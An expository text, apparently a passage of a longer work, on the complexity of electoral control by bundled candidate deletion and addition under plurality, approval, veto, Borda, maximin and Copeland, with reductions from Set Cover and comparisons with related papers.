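Suppose the chair may delete three candidates and chooses s₁, s₃ and g. Voter 1's ranking then begins d, x₄, p, so she gives her third point to p. Voter 2 still gives her points to p, f₁ and f₂. So p beats d by two points to one, although x₄ is still on the ballot.

With larger t, more element candidates can stay. Under 6-Approval, G has four members, so a chair with four deletions could remove all of G and keep every element candidate. Voter 1's top six would then be d, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ and p.

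The theorem is still correct, because the count from the t-Veto proof applies here too. For p to be in voter 1's top t, at most t − 2 candidates may remain between d and p. That block initially contains r elements and t − 2 dummies, so the number of elements that remain is at most the number of members of G that the chair has deleted. We can replace each of these deletions with the deletion of a set candidate containing one of the remaining elements, which again gives a cover of at most h sets.

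In the 3-Approval example, replacing g with s₄ gives S₁, S₃ and S₄. In the 6-Approval example, one can replace the four dummies with set candidates for x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. Choosing s₁ for x₁ and x₂, and s₂ for x₃ and x₄, gives a cover of two sets, which is within the budget of four.

The exchange does not harm the chair's plan either. Voter 1 ranks the set candidates below p and voter 2 ranks them below d, so deleting a set candidate affects the contest only through the elements in his bundle. Chen and colleagues use the same reasoning in the paper's t-Veto proof, where they observe that it is never a mistake to remove elements instead of dummies, and they make a similar remark about making p win under t-Approval. The t-Approval proof for stopping d omits this step.

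The dummies in G fill places in voter 1's top t so that, if the chair deletes none of them, p enters the top t exactly when he has deleted all the elements. The votes don't prevent him from deleting members of G, but the exchange argument covers that case. The dummies in F keep d out of voter 2's top t. The chair gains nothing by deleting them, because voter 2 ranks d directly behind them.

Lin's construction for single deletion protects its dummies in the second way, but uses separate dummies for each vote. The two-voter election needs only 2t − 3 dummies in total, however large the Set Cover instance is.

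### Three voters under plurality

The two-voter construction does not work for plurality. It relies on a voter who always gives d a point and can later give one to p as well, but under plurality each voter has only one point to give. The point that p gains has to come from a voter who does not support d, so Chen and colleagues use three voters:

- voter 1: element candidates, p, set candidates, d
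- voter 2: d, element candidates, p, set candidates
- voter 3: p, d, element candidates, set candidates

Voter 2 always gives her point to d. Voter 3 gives hers to p, but if the chair deletes p, it goes to d. Then d has two of the three points and nobody can match him, so the chair has to keep p.

While p is on the ballot, d has exactly one point, because voter 1 ranks d below p. If any element candidates are left, one of them gets voter 1's point, so that candidate, d and p have one point each, and d shares first place. If all the element candidates have been deleted, voter 1's point goes to p, who beats d by two points to one.

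| Deleted | Voter 1's point | Voter 2's point | Voter 3's point | Result for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | x₁ | d | p | ties for first place |
| s₁ and s₂ | p | d | p | loses |
| s₁ and s₃ | x₄ | d | p | ties for first place |
| s₁ and p | x₃ | d | d | wins alone |

The chair can therefore stop d exactly when he can keep p and remove every element candidate with at most h deletions. By the exchange argument, he can do this exactly when a cover of at most h sets exists. The exchange is safe because all three voters rank the set candidates below p.

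This election has no dummies, so every single element has to be deleted. With 100 elements and 50 sets, it has 152 candidates and three voters.

With single deletion, comparing r with the budget would settle both this election and the two-voter one.

### Why fewer voters are not enough

Chen and colleagues remark that some of the voter numbers in their theorems may be the smallest possible and others may not. The numbers for these three rules cannot be lowered unless P = NP. For t-Veto this is obvious, since an election needs at least one voter.

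Under t-Approval with one voter, each candidate has one point or none. If d is a winner, he has one point, and he keeps it because deletions never take points away from a remaining candidate. Nobody can have more than one point, so the chair cannot stop d by deleting candidates, with or without bundles, and the chair's problem is trivial.

Under plurality with two voters, a winning d has at least one point and keeps it whichever other candidates the chair deletes. That leaves at most one point for anybody else, so d remains a winner.

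More generally, a candidate with at least half of all the points under plurality stays a winner whichever other candidates the chair deletes, because the others can never have more than half between them. With one or two voters, every winner has at least half. With three voters, a winner has less than half only if three candidates have one point each, so the chair can turn d from a winner into a loser only if the election starts with a three-way tie, as the one in the proof does.

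These arguments also explain why t-Veto needs fewer voters than t-Approval, even though the two rules are equivalent for a fixed number of candidates. In a one-voter election under t-Approval, d has the highest possible score if the voter approves d, and keeps it whichever other candidates are deleted. Under t-Veto, d has the highest possible score if the voter does not veto d, but deleting other candidates can cause the voter to veto d.

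The theorems concern elections with exactly one, two or three voters, but it is easy to add more without making the problem easier:

- Under t-Veto, one can use any number of identical copies of the single voter. All the veto counts grow by the same factor, so the winners stay the same.
- Under t-Approval, one can use equally many copies of both voters. For an odd total, one adds a voter who ranks d first and p second. She gives both of them a point, so p still needs the points of voter 1 and her copies to get ahead.
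- Under plurality, one can add pairs of voters, one ranking d first and p second, the other p first and d second. For an even total, one also adds a voter who ranks a new candidate z first and d second, and places z last in all the other votes. Deleting z would give d another point, so it does not help the chair.

So bundled deletion is NP-hard for every fixed number of voters starting at one under t-Veto, two under t-Approval with t ≥ 2, and three under plurality.

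### If a tie is enough

The three proofs above use the nonunique-winner model, which *Control in the Presence of Manipulators* (2013) treats as probably the more natural one. In the unique-winner model, a tie for first place is enough for the chair to succeed. In *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, Faliszewski and colleagues swap the two names for destructive control.

Many of the results in *Control in the Presence of Manipulators* hold in both models, but the choice of model matters for bundled deletion with few voters.

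In each of the three elections above, d starts out tied for first place. In the unique-winner model, a tie is enough for the chair, so he has already succeeded without deleting anyone, and the answer is yes whether or not a cover exists. The constructions as they stand therefore do not prove NP-hardness in that model, and the result of trying to repair them depends on the rule.

For plurality, three voters are now too few for hardness, because a sole winner has at least two of the three points and no other candidate can tie with him. With four voters, the problem is hard again. Adding a second copy of voter 2 gives d two points at the start, against one each for p and an element candidate. Deleting all the elements gives p a second point and so a tie with d, while deleting p only gives d a third point. The chair can therefore force a tie exactly when a cover of at most h sets exists.

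For t-Approval with t of at least 2, two voters are still enough, but with different votes:

- voter 1: d, element candidates, G, p, set candidates, F
- voter 2: d, p, F, element candidates, set candidates, G

G again has t − 2 members, but F now has t − 2 + h. Both voters always give d a point, so the chair needs another candidate to get two points. Voter 2 follows d with p and the members of F, a group of t − 1 + h candidates. The chair can delete at most h of them, so at least t − 1 remain and receive all of voter 2's other points. Voter 1 ranks the whole group behind the elements and G, so a member of the group can get a point from her only if at most t − 2 elements and members of G remain in total, the same condition as before. The exchange argument then yields a cover. Conversely, if the chair deletes the set candidates of a cover, p gets a point from both voters and ties with d.

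Under t-Veto, the hardness for few voters disappears. If d is the sole winner, every other candidate must have at least one veto. The n voters cast at most n · t vetoes, so if there are more than n · t other candidates, one of them has no veto, d is not the sole winner, and the answer is yes without any deletions. Otherwise, the chair can try every set of deletions, of which there are at most 2ⁿᵗ. For three voters under 2-Veto, that is at most 64 sets. For every fixed t, bundled deletion is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters if a tie is enough for the chair to succeed.

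| Rule | Fewest voters for NP-hardness if d may not even tie | Fewest voters for NP-hardness if a tie is enough |
|---|---|---|
| t-Veto, t fixed | 1 | none: tractable for every fixed number of voters |
| t-Approval, t fixed and at least 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Plurality | 3 | 4 |

Chen and colleagues ask whether the choice between the two models can change the complexity of their problems. It does for bundled deletion under t-Veto, unless P = NP.

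If a committee always breaks ties, the two models coincide, and the tie-breaking rule determines which column applies. If every tie involving d is broken in his favour, he loses only when somebody strictly beats him, as in the middle column. If every such tie is broken against him, he wins only when he is alone in first place, as in the last column. For a hiring committee of three that votes by plurality, the chair's problem is NP-hard when ties favour d. When ties go against d, he needs at least two first places to win, so if he is winning, deleting other candidates cannot make him lose.

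## Borda with two voters

Of all these rules, Borda is the one under which bundles change the most. Deleting candidates one at a time takes only polynomial time with any number of voters, while bundled deletion is already NP-hard with two. Chen and colleagues prove the hardness with the same bundles as before, so deleting a set candidate also removes the element candidates of his set. The other candidates are d, the rival p and a dummy z, and the two voters rank everyone as follows:

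- voter 1: d, element candidates, p, set candidates, z
- voter 2: p, z, d, element candidates in reverse order, set candidates in reverse order

In the four-element example, where the chair has two deletions and only S₁ and S₂ form a cover, the votes are:

- voter 1: d, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, p, s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, z
- voter 2: p, z, d, x₄, x₃, x₂, x₁, s₄, s₃, s₂, s₁

### The scores before any deletion

With r elements and q sets there are r + q + 3 candidates, so each voter gives r + q + 2 points to her favourite and one point less to each candidate down her ranking.

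| Candidate | From voter 1 | From voter 2 | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | r + q + 2 | r + q | 2r + 2q + 2 | 18 |
| p | q + 1 | r + q + 2 | r + 2q + 3 | 15 |
| element candidate xᵢ | r + q + 2 − i | q + i − 1 | r + 2q + 1 | 13 |
| z | 0 | r + q + 1 | r + q + 1 | 9 |
| set candidate sⱼ | q + 1 − j | j − 1 | q | 4 |

Each voter in the example gives out 10 + 9 + … + 0 = 55 points, and the scores add up to the expected total for two voters, 18 + 15 + 4 · 13 + 9 + 4 · 4 = 110.

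Because voter 2 reverses the two blocks, the position i or j cancels out, so all element candidates have the same score, and so do all set candidates. This shortens the arithmetic, but the proof would work without it. If voter 2 listed the elements in the same order as voter 1, x₁ would have 16 points and x₄ would have 10. Candidate x₁ would then be ahead of p but still behind d, and would stay behind d after any deletion because both voters prefer d to x₁.

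### How far d is ahead of p

At the start, d leads p by r − 1 points. To see what deletions do to this lead, let y be the number of element candidates still on the ballot, and suppose p and z are still there too. Voter 1 ranks the y element candidates between d and p, so she gives d y + 1 points more than p. Voter 2 ranks only z between p and d, so she gives p two points more than d. The lead of d is therefore

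(y + 1) − 2 = y − 1.

If the chair deletes z, voter 2 gives p only one point more than d, and the lead is y. Deleting a set candidate doesn't change the lead, because both voters rank the set candidates below p and d, so each deletion lowers the scores of p and d by two points each.

| Deleted | Elements left | Points of d | Points of p | Result for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 4 | 18 | 15 | wins alone |
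| s₁ and s₂ | 0 | 6 | 7 | loses |
| s₁ and s₃ | 1 | 8 | 8 | ties for first place |
| s₂ and s₄ | 2 | 10 | 9 | wins alone |
| s₁ and z | 2 | 11 | 9 | wins alone |

If even one element remains, d ties with p and is saved. The chair has to remove all four elements and keep z. Of the 45 pairs he could delete, only the pair s₁ and s₂ does this.

### What z is for

In a two-voter Borda election, if d is a winner and deleting other candidates can put p ahead of d, the two voters must disagree about p and d. If both preferred d, p could never overtake d, and if both preferred p, d would already have lost. Once no candidate is ranked between p and d in either vote, each is one point ahead of the other in one vote, so they tie. Without z, they would tie in this way after the chair deleted all the elements, and d would still share first place.

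Candidate z gives p the one extra point p needs. In the second vote, z is ranked between p and d, which widens p's lead over d. In the first vote, z is ranked last and so does not widen d's lead over p. The chair may delete z, but doing so would only work against the chair's goal. In the example with a budget of three, deleting s₁, s₂ and z leaves d and p tied at 5.

### Why nobody else can beat d

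Both voters prefer d to every element candidate and every set candidate, so d scores at least two points more than each of them, no matter which other candidates are deleted.

Candidate z needs a separate check because one voter ranks z above d. Voter 1 always ranks d first and z last, so if m′ candidates remain, d gets m′ − 1 more points than z from this vote. Voter 2 ranks z directly above d, which gives z one more point than d. In total, d is m′ − 2 points ahead of z. This lead is never negative, and it is zero only when d and z are the last two candidates, where they tie and d still wins.

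That leaves p, so the chair must keep p. If there is a cover of at most h sets, the chair deletes the corresponding set candidates. Then p and z remain, no element candidate does, and p leads d by one point. Conversely, if the chair has prevented d from winning with at most h deletions, he has kept p and z and removed every element candidate. The usual exchange then gives a cover of at most h sets, and it is safe here because set candidates don't affect the contest between p and d.

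### Two is the smallest possible number

With one voter, d wins exactly when the voter ranks d first, and deleting other candidates cannot move d out of first place. The one-voter problem is therefore not NP-hard unless P = NP.

More voters don't make the problem easier. For three voters, one can drop z and add a second voter who prefers p:

- voter 1: d, element candidates, p, set candidates
- voters 2 and 3: p, d, element candidates, set candidates

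Candidate d gets y + 1 more points than p from voter 1, and p gets one more point than d from each of the other two voters, so d's lead is again y − 1. The majority for p now supplies the point that previously came from z. Any larger number of voters can be reached by adding pairs of voters to the two-voter or three-voter construction. In each pair, one voter ranks d first and p second, the other ranks p first and d second, and both rank z last if it is present. The two voters cancel each other out in the contest between p and d. Bundled deletion under Borda is therefore NP-hard for every fixed number of at least two voters.

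The choice of winner model hardly matters here. If a tie is enough for the chair, we leave z out of the two-voter election. The lead of d is then y, so d wins alone until the last element is deleted, and then ties with p. If the chair deletes p, both voters rank d first. A single voter never produces a tie, so the minimum for Borda is two voters in both models.

### Why additive gains are no longer enough

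In the two-voter election, each candidate still has a fixed gain against a given rival, which is what makes single deletion easy. Deleting an element candidate brings p one point closer to d, deleting z moves p one point further from d, and deleting a set candidate changes nothing. The total effect of deleting any collection of bundles is the sum of the gains of all the deleted candidates.

When the chosen bundles overlap, the shared candidates count only once. In the example, p starts three points behind d and must gain four to overtake d.

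| Deleted | Sum of the two separate gains | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ and s₂ | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 |
| s₁ and s₃ | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 |
| s₂ and s₃ | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 |
| s₁ and s₄ | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| s₂ and s₄ | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 |
| s₃ and s₄ | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |

The second and third pairs each fall one point short, because S₁ and S₃ share x₂, and S₂ and S₃ share x₃. Judged only by their separate gains, the first three pairs would look equally good, and each would seem to be enough.

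The chair might try to allow for this by picking the bundle with the largest gain, recomputing the gains of the others, and picking again, but this can also fail. Take six elements, the sets {x₁, x₂, x₃}, {x₄, x₅, x₆} and {x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅}, and a budget of two. The first two sets form a cover, so the chair can succeed. But the third set has the largest gain, and if the chair starts with it, x₁ and x₆ remain. No single deletion removes both, so he ends with one element on the ballot and a tie.

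### If the bundles do not overlap

The difficulty comes entirely from overlaps between bundles. Kellerhals and colleagues, who study bundles of voters, call bundles disjoint if any two of them are either identical or have no member in common. The definition has to allow identical bundles because everyone belongs to his own bundle, so if a and b share a bundle, it must be the bundle of both. Disjoint bundles divide the candidates into separate groups, and deleting any member removes the whole group. The bundles in the Set Cover construction are not disjoint, even if no two sets overlap, because x₁'s bundle contains only x₁, who also belongs to the bundle of s₁.

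With disjoint bundles, the chair's problem under Borda is solvable in polynomial time for any number of voters. The algorithm for single deletion still works if it treats bundles as it did candidates. For each rival p, it rules out deleting any bundle that contains p or d. It computes the gain of each remaining bundle as the sum of its members' gains, then deletes up to k bundles with the largest positive gains.

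No candidate belongs to two groups, so the gain from deleting a group does not depend on which other groups are deleted, and the gains of several groups add up. The exchange argument for single deletion therefore applies to whole groups, and no other choice of at most k groups has a larger total gain.

Suppose the votes in the four-element example stay the same, but the groups are {s₁, x₁, x₂} and {s₂, x₃, x₄}, and each other candidate forms its own group. Against the rival p, these two groups have a gain of 2 each, z's group has a gain of −1, and the groups of s₃ and s₄ have a gain of 0. With a budget of two, the algorithm deletes both three-candidate groups and p overtakes d, but with a budget of one, p remains one point behind.

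Kellerhals and colleagues found the same pattern for plurality when the chair adds or deletes disjoint bundles of voters to stop a candidate from winning. They also fix a rival and then choose bundles greedily. This works under plurality because each voter changes the score difference between two candidates by a fixed amount, whereas the effect of deleting a candidate is not fixed.

Requiring disjoint bundles makes deleting candidates easier under plurality, t-Approval and t-Veto only when there are few voters. With many voters, the problem remains NP-hard because it includes deleting single candidates as a special case. Under plurality with few voters, the chair can again start by choosing which voters should end up giving p a point. Every candidate these voters rank above p must be deleted, and since each candidate belongs to only one bundle, this determines which bundles to delete. The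 chair rejects the choice if it would remove p or d, and otherwise recounts the votes. Deleting more bundles could give d more points but would not gain p any from the chosen voters. Under Veto, the same reasoning applies to the voters who should end up vetoing d.

For fixed t ≥ 2, the table method for single deletion still works if each step keeps or deletes a whole bundle instead of one candidate. So with disjoint bundles, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters under all of these rules for fixed t. With overlapping bundles, however, it is NP-hard with one, two or three voters.

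### Overlaps that are harmless and overlaps that are not

Kellerhals and colleagues call bundles symmetric if, whenever b belongs to the bundle of a, a also belongs to the bundle of b. Symmetric bundles lie between disjoint and arbitrary ones. Friendship is an example: if a is friends with b, and b with e, the bundles of a and e both contain b without being identical.

Symmetry alone does not make the problem easy. Given any graph, we introduce one candidate for each vertex, whose bundle consists of that candidate and his neighbours. We use the two votes from the Borda proof, with the vertex candidates in place of the elements and no set candidates. As before, p beats d exactly when all the vertex candidates have been deleted and z remains. Removing them all with k deletions means choosing k vertices so that every other vertex has a chosen neighbour, which is Dominating Set. Kellerhals and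 colleagues use the same counting argument in a proof about deleting voters. In their election, the despised candidate has one supporter for each vertex, and his opponent has a single supporter, who corresponds to z.

If symmetric bundles also have at most three members, the two versions of their voter problem that aim to stop a candidate can be solved in polynomial time, because each voter is linked to at most two others and the links form only paths and cycles. The same idea works for Borda. Against a fixed rival, an algorithm can follow each path or cycle and decide whether to delete each candidate in turn. Whether a candidate disappears depends only on the decisions about that candidate and its two neighbours, so the algorithm only needs to store the last two decisions and the number of deletions so far, plus the first two decisions on a cycle. It then uses a final table to combine the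 best gains from the separate paths and cycles within the budget.

### Candidates with labels

Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2014) developed a model that also uses disjoint groups at about the same time, in *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition*. They mainly study chairs who split an election into preliminary rounds. They give each voter a colour, or label, and require voters with the same label to stay together. If the chair is drawing district boundaries, for example, residents of one building might share a label. They also mention a department that divides job applicants among several preliminary votes and wants to keep applicants from the same subfield together. They extend the idea to adding and deleting groups. They write out only the versions for voters but note that those for candidates are completely analogous.

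Each candidate has just one label, so the groups are disjoint. Chen and colleagues mention this model as a simpler alternative to their own. They suspect that it might be much easier computationally and note that their hardness techniques would not apply to it. In the four-element example, deleting s₁ and deleting s₃ must both remove x₂, but deleting s₁ must not remove s₃, which is impossible with one label per candidate. The argument for disjoint bundles confirms their suspicion for a chair who wants to stop d under Borda, provided that deleting all candidates with one label counts as one deletion.

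Erdélyi and colleagues instead limit the number of individuals the chair can delete, so a group of five uses up five deletions. Picking the groups with the largest gains is then no longer optimal. Suppose the chair can delete four individuals and there are three groups. One has three members and a gain of 3, and the other two have two members and a gain of 2 each. A chair who starts with the largest gain has one deletion left, which is too few for a second group, and stops at 3. Deleting the two smaller groups gains 4.

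This is the knapsack problem, in which one packs items of different sizes and values into a limited space. It is NP-hard when the sizes can be very large, but here no group is larger than the number of candidates. The chair can go through the groups one by one and record the largest gain possible with 0, 1, 2, … individual deletions. For each rival, this takes at most about m · k steps once he knows the gains, so the problem can still be solved in polynomial time under Borda with this budget.

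Labels can still make a problem harder when the chair wants a particular candidate to win. Under plurality, adding or deleting individual voters for this purpose is solvable in polynomial time, but Erdélyi and colleagues proved that the problem becomes NP-complete with labelled groups. Kellerhals and colleagues also found that their constructive problems remain hard with disjoint bundles, even though a whole bundle counts as only one addition or deletion. Each group has a separate gain against every opponent, as in the constructive problem for Borda.

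## How the results compare across rules and kinds of control

Borda is not the only rule under which bundles turn an easy problem into a hard one. The same happens under two rules that compare candidates in pairs:

- Maximin: a candidate's score is the number of voters who prefer him to the opponent against whom he does worst.
- Copeland: a candidate gets one point for every opponent he beats in a head-to-head majority contest and α points for every tie, where α is a fixed number from 0 to 1.

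The table compares all the rules for a chair who wants to stop d from winning. The last column gives the number of voters for which Chen and colleagues prove bundled deletion NP-hard.

| Rule | Single deletion, many voters | Single deletion, few voters | Bundled deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | NP-hard | FPT | NP-hard with 3 voters |
| Veto | NP-hard | FPT | NP-hard with 1 voter |
| t-Approval, t ≥ 2 | NP-hard | FPT | NP-hard with 2 voters |
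| t-Veto, t ≥ 2 | NP-hard | FPT | NP-hard with 1 voter |
| Borda | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard with 2 voters |
| Maximin | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard with 5 voters |
| Copeland | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard with 3 voters |

Single deletion is easy under both Copeland and Borda because each deletion changes the score difference between p and d by a fixed amount.

Maximin needs a different argument. Deleting a candidate never lowers anyone else's maximin score. To help a rival p, the chair deletes the opponents against whom p does worst, starting with the worst, and checks after each deletion whether p has overtaken d, because a further deletion may also raise d's score.

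### Maximin and Copeland with bundles

For Copeland, Chen and colleagues combine the usual Set Cover bundles with three votes:

- voter 1: p, d, element candidates, set candidates
- voter 2: d, element candidates, p, set candidates
- voter 3: element candidates in reverse order, p, d, set candidates in reverse order

These votes form a majority cycle. Two of the three voters prefer p to d, two prefer d to each element candidate, and two prefer each element candidate to p. Everyone ranks the set candidates last. If y element candidates remain, d beats all of them, while p beats d but none of them. So d leads p by y − 1 points, as in the Borda proof, and p gets ahead only when every element candidate has been deleted. No element candidate can overtake d, because each loses to d and beats at most p, the other element candidates and the set candidates.

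A cycle of strict majorities needs at least three voters. With only two, a strict majority must include both, and preferences that both share cannot form a cycle.

The published proof for maximin uses five voters. It has two copies each of votes 2 and 3 and an extra candidate e, whom the third group ranks first. None of this is necessary, since the three Copeland votes also work for maximin. While p is on the ballot, d has one point, because only voter 2 prefers d to p. Candidate p also has one point as long as an element remains, since only voter 1 prefers p to it, and two points afterwards. In the four-element example, the scores are:

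| Deleted | Copeland: d, p | Maximin: d, p | Result for d under both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 8, 5 | 1, 1 | ties for first place |
| s₁ and s₂ | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | loses |
| s₁ and s₃ | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | ties for first place |

For maximin, three is the smallest number of voters for which the problem can be NP-hard, unless P = NP. With two voters, each voter's favourite has at least one point, so a winning d does too, and no opponent ranks above d in both votes. Deleting candidates cannot change that, so no opponent can reach two points and d remains a winner.

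For Copeland, the smallest number of voters needed for NP-hardness depends on how the rule treats ties. If α is below 1, the two votes from the Borda proof are enough, because they give d a lead of (1 − α)(y − 1) over p as long as z remains. If a tie counts as a full win, two voters are too few, because a candidate then wins exactly when no opponent ranks above him in both votes, and deleting other candidates cannot make such a winner lose. Schlotter and Cechlárová found the same dependence on ties when parties choose nominees.

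### Stopping a candidate and making one win

When the chair adds or deletes one candidate at a time and there are few voters, the difficulty depends mostly on his aim. Stopping d is fixed-parameter tractable under the approval-type rules (t-Approval and t-Veto, including plurality and Veto) and polynomial under the other three, whether he adds or deletes. Making p win is usually harder:

| Rule | Making p win by adding | Making p win by deleting |
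|---|---|---|
| Plurality | W[1]-hard | FPT |
| Veto, t-Approval and t-Veto with t ≥ 2 | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Borda | NP-hard with 10 voters | NP-hard with 10 voters |
| Maximin | NP-hard with 10 voters | polynomial |
| Copeland | NP-hard with 20 voters | NP-hard with 26 voters |

Under a standard assumption, the W[1]-hard problems in the table are not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters. They are all in XP.

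The two exceptions, deletion under plurality and under maximin, arise because deleting candidates never lowers the scores of those who remain. Under plurality, the chair again chooses p's voters first and deletes everyone they rank above p. He then has to delete any candidate with more points than p, and he repeats this step until p wins or he has made more than k deletions. Under maximin, the chair first chooses p's final score. He deletes every opponent against whom p does worse than that score, and then everyone whose own score is higher than it.

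Under Veto, no such chain of forced deletions exists. The chair can deal with a candidate who has fewer vetoes than p either by deleting that candidate or by deleting others ranked below, so that the candidate gets more vetoes. Chen and colleagues use this choice to encode Multi-Colored Clique, the problem of choosing one vertex of each colour so that every two chosen vertices share an edge. For three colours, their election has 120 voters, however large the graph. Twelve of them rank p last, and no deletion can remove these vetoes. The chair's budget leaves at least ten candidates on the ballot, so p can win only if exactly ten remain, with twelve vetoes each. These are p, three vertices, and two candidates for each of the three edges between those vertices.

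### Adding and deleting bundles

With bundles, the easy and hard cases are different for the approval-type rules. Deleting bundles is NP-hard with at most three voters, whether the chair wants to stop d or make p win, but adding bundles is polynomial for any fixed number of voters, whichever the goal. The chair can choose the t candidates who should end up at the top or bottom of each vote, and a bundle that brings in each new one, so he never needs more than t bundles per voter.

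Plurality illustrates the reason for the difference. When deleting candidates, the chair can move a voter's point to p only by removing everyone she ranks above p, and there may be thousands of them. When adding candidates, he can take a voter's point from d by bringing in one candidate whom she prefers to everyone on the ballot. Both tasks resemble Set Cover, but the elements are candidates for deletion and voters for addition. For a fixed rival on the ballot, a bundle's effect depends only on the set of voters whose first places its members would take. With five voters, there are at most 32 such sets, however many bundles the chair can choose from.

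For a chair who wants to stop d, the results are:

| Rule | Adding bundles | Deleting bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | FPT | NP-hard with 3 voters |
| Veto | FPT | NP-hard with 1 voter |
| t-Approval, t ≥ 2 | W[1]-hard, in XP | NP-hard with 2 voters |
| t-Veto, t ≥ 2 | in XP, otherwise left open | NP-hard with 1 voter |
| Borda | NP-hard with 2 voters | NP-hard with 2 voters |
| Maximin | polynomial | NP-hard with 3 voters |
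| Copeland | NP-hard with 3 voters | NP-hard with 3 voters |

Maximin has the sharpest contrast. If adding bundles can put p ahead of d, two bundles are enough. One brings in p, if p is not already running, and the other brings in the opponent against whom d does worst. Leaving out the rest never lowers p's score, so the chair can try every pair of bundles.

Under Borda, adding candidates is as hard as deleting them because each added candidate that a voter ranks between p and d changes the difference between their scores. Chen and colleagues give d a lead that p can overcome only if all the element candidates join the election, so the chair again needs a cover.

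For bundles of voters instead of candidates, Kellerhals and colleagues conclude that stopping a candidate tends to be easier than making one win.

### Why t-Approval is harder than plurality

With t of at least 2, a bundle can take a point from d and also push p out of a voter's top t. Chen and colleagues use this side effect in another reduction from Multi-Colored Clique. For three colours and 2-Approval, a slightly corrected version needs eight voters:

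| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| one for each pair of colours | edges between these colours, a dummy, d |
| one for each colour | vertices of this colour, p, a dummy |
| two more | d, a dummy |

At first, the ballot contains only d, p and one dummy for each voter. Candidate d has five points and p has three. Adding an edge candidate also brings in the edge's two endpoints, and the chair may add three bundles. To put p ahead, the chair must take three points from d, which requires one edge for each pair of colours. Candidate p must also keep all three points, so only one vertex of each colour may join. The three edges must therefore form a triangle.

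For h colours, the published version has h voters in the last group. With that number, d and p tie, so d is still a winner in the nonunique-winner model. Using h − 1 voters, as in the table, repairs the proof.

### The open case for t-Veto

The full version of *Elections with Few Voters* is inconsistent about the corresponding problem for t-Veto. In a list of results, stopping d by adding bundles is W[1]-hard under t-Veto for every t ≥ 2, but the theorem that follows is about t-Approval. The summary table has a question mark for all t ≥ 2, and the closing section mentions only 2-Veto as open. The list apparently contains a mistake, and no later paper seems to have settled the complexity for t-Veto.

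For every fixed t, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable. If the chair stops d from winning by adding bundles, at least one voter still vetoes d and so ranks at most t − 1 candidates below d. The algorithm tries every voter as this one, together with every possible set of new candidates below d in her vote. It then uses only bundles that add no other candidates below d in that vote. Whichever of these bundles the chair adds, d keeps at least one veto.

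If the budget is at most 2t, the algorithm tries all selections, which takes polynomial time for fixed t. If the budget is larger and there are n voters and more than (2t) to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹ usable bundles, the chair can use a theorem by Erdős and Szekeres on ordered sequences. It guarantees that 2t + 1 of the candidates to whom these bundles belong appear in the same order or its reverse in every vote. When the chair adds their bundles, the middle candidate has at least t others below him in every vote, so nobody vetoes him and d loses.

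If there are fewer usable bundles, the algorithm tries all selections within the budget, and their number depends only on n and t. For 2-Veto with three voters, the limit is 256 bundles. Trying every subset of 256 bundles is infeasible in practice, but it is enough to classify the problem. Adding bundles to stop d under t-Veto therefore has the same classification as under plurality and Veto, and a different one from t-Approval.

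### Several despised candidates

The chair may want every member of a group to lose, such as all the applicants from one school. Yang and Wang studied this problem for single changes in *Anyone But Them* (2017). The chair cannot delete anyone in the group.

Under Borda, it can be impossible to stop two candidates together even when each is easy to stop separately. In the earlier example, the two voters have the rankings d, a, p, e, b and e, b, p, d, a. Deleting a stops only d, deleting b stops only e, and deleting both leaves d, p and e tied. Also deleting p, or deleting only p, still doesn't stop d and e together.

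When there are several despised candidates, a rival has to overtake all of them at once, so each deletion has a separate gain against each one. Yang and Wang proved that the problem is NP-hard under Borda if the number of despised candidates is unbounded, but polynomial if it is fixed. For each rival, their algorithm fills a table of all the combinations of total gains that up to k deletions can produce. With ten voters and a budget of 20 deletions, the total gain against one despised candidate has at most 401 possible values. Two despised candidates give about 160,000 combinations and five give about 10¹³. The exponent grows with the number of despised candidates, so the algorithm runs in XP time but not FPT time.

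Under Borda, stopping a large group of candidates from winning is NP-hard even with ten voters. The proof adapts the ten-voter election for making p win, in which every edge candidate starts one point ahead of p and loses one point relative to p for each of its endpoints that the chair deletes. To make the edge candidates the group that the chair has to stop, one can bring p level with them by adding a second dummy next to the existing one and reversing the order of the two dummies within each pair of votes. Then p gets ahead of all the edge candidates exactly when the deleted vertices touch every edge, and no other candidate can get ahead of them all.

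The three rules that are equally easy for one despised candidate differ for larger groups:

| Rule | Any number of despised candidates | Number of despised candidates as the parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | NP-hard | XP |
| Copeland | NP-hard | FPT |
| Maximin | polynomial | polynomial |

Under Copeland, each deletion lowers the score of the rival and of each despised candidate by one point, α points or nothing. So with j despised candidates there are at most 3ʲ⁺¹ types of deletion, and the chair can use an integer program to choose how many of each type to make. Under maximin, the chair can still delete the opponents against whom the rival does worst, since deletions never lower the scores of the despised candidates.

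Gupta and colleagues extended their Borda hardness result, parameterized by the number of deletions, to Copeland. They also describe the Borda problem as FPT in the number of despised candidates and credit this result to Yang and Wang, but Yang and Wang prove only that the problem is in XP.

### Procedures with an agenda

Two parliamentary procedures suggest that the contrast between plurality and the pairwise rules extends further. Both take the candidates, usually bills or motions, in a fixed order called the agenda. Under the amendment procedure, the first two candidates face each other, the majority winner faces the third, and so on. Under the successive procedure, the winner is the first candidate on the agenda whom more than half of the voters each prefer to all later candidates.

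Yang's *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) shows that, under the amendment procedure, one can decide in polynomial time whether deleting individual candidates can stop a given candidate from winning. Under the successive procedure, the same problem is NP-hard, and W[1]-hard in the number of deletions. As under plurality, a voter there supports a candidate only if she ranks that candidate above every other in a set, so the chair may have to delete many candidates in that set before she supports a rival.

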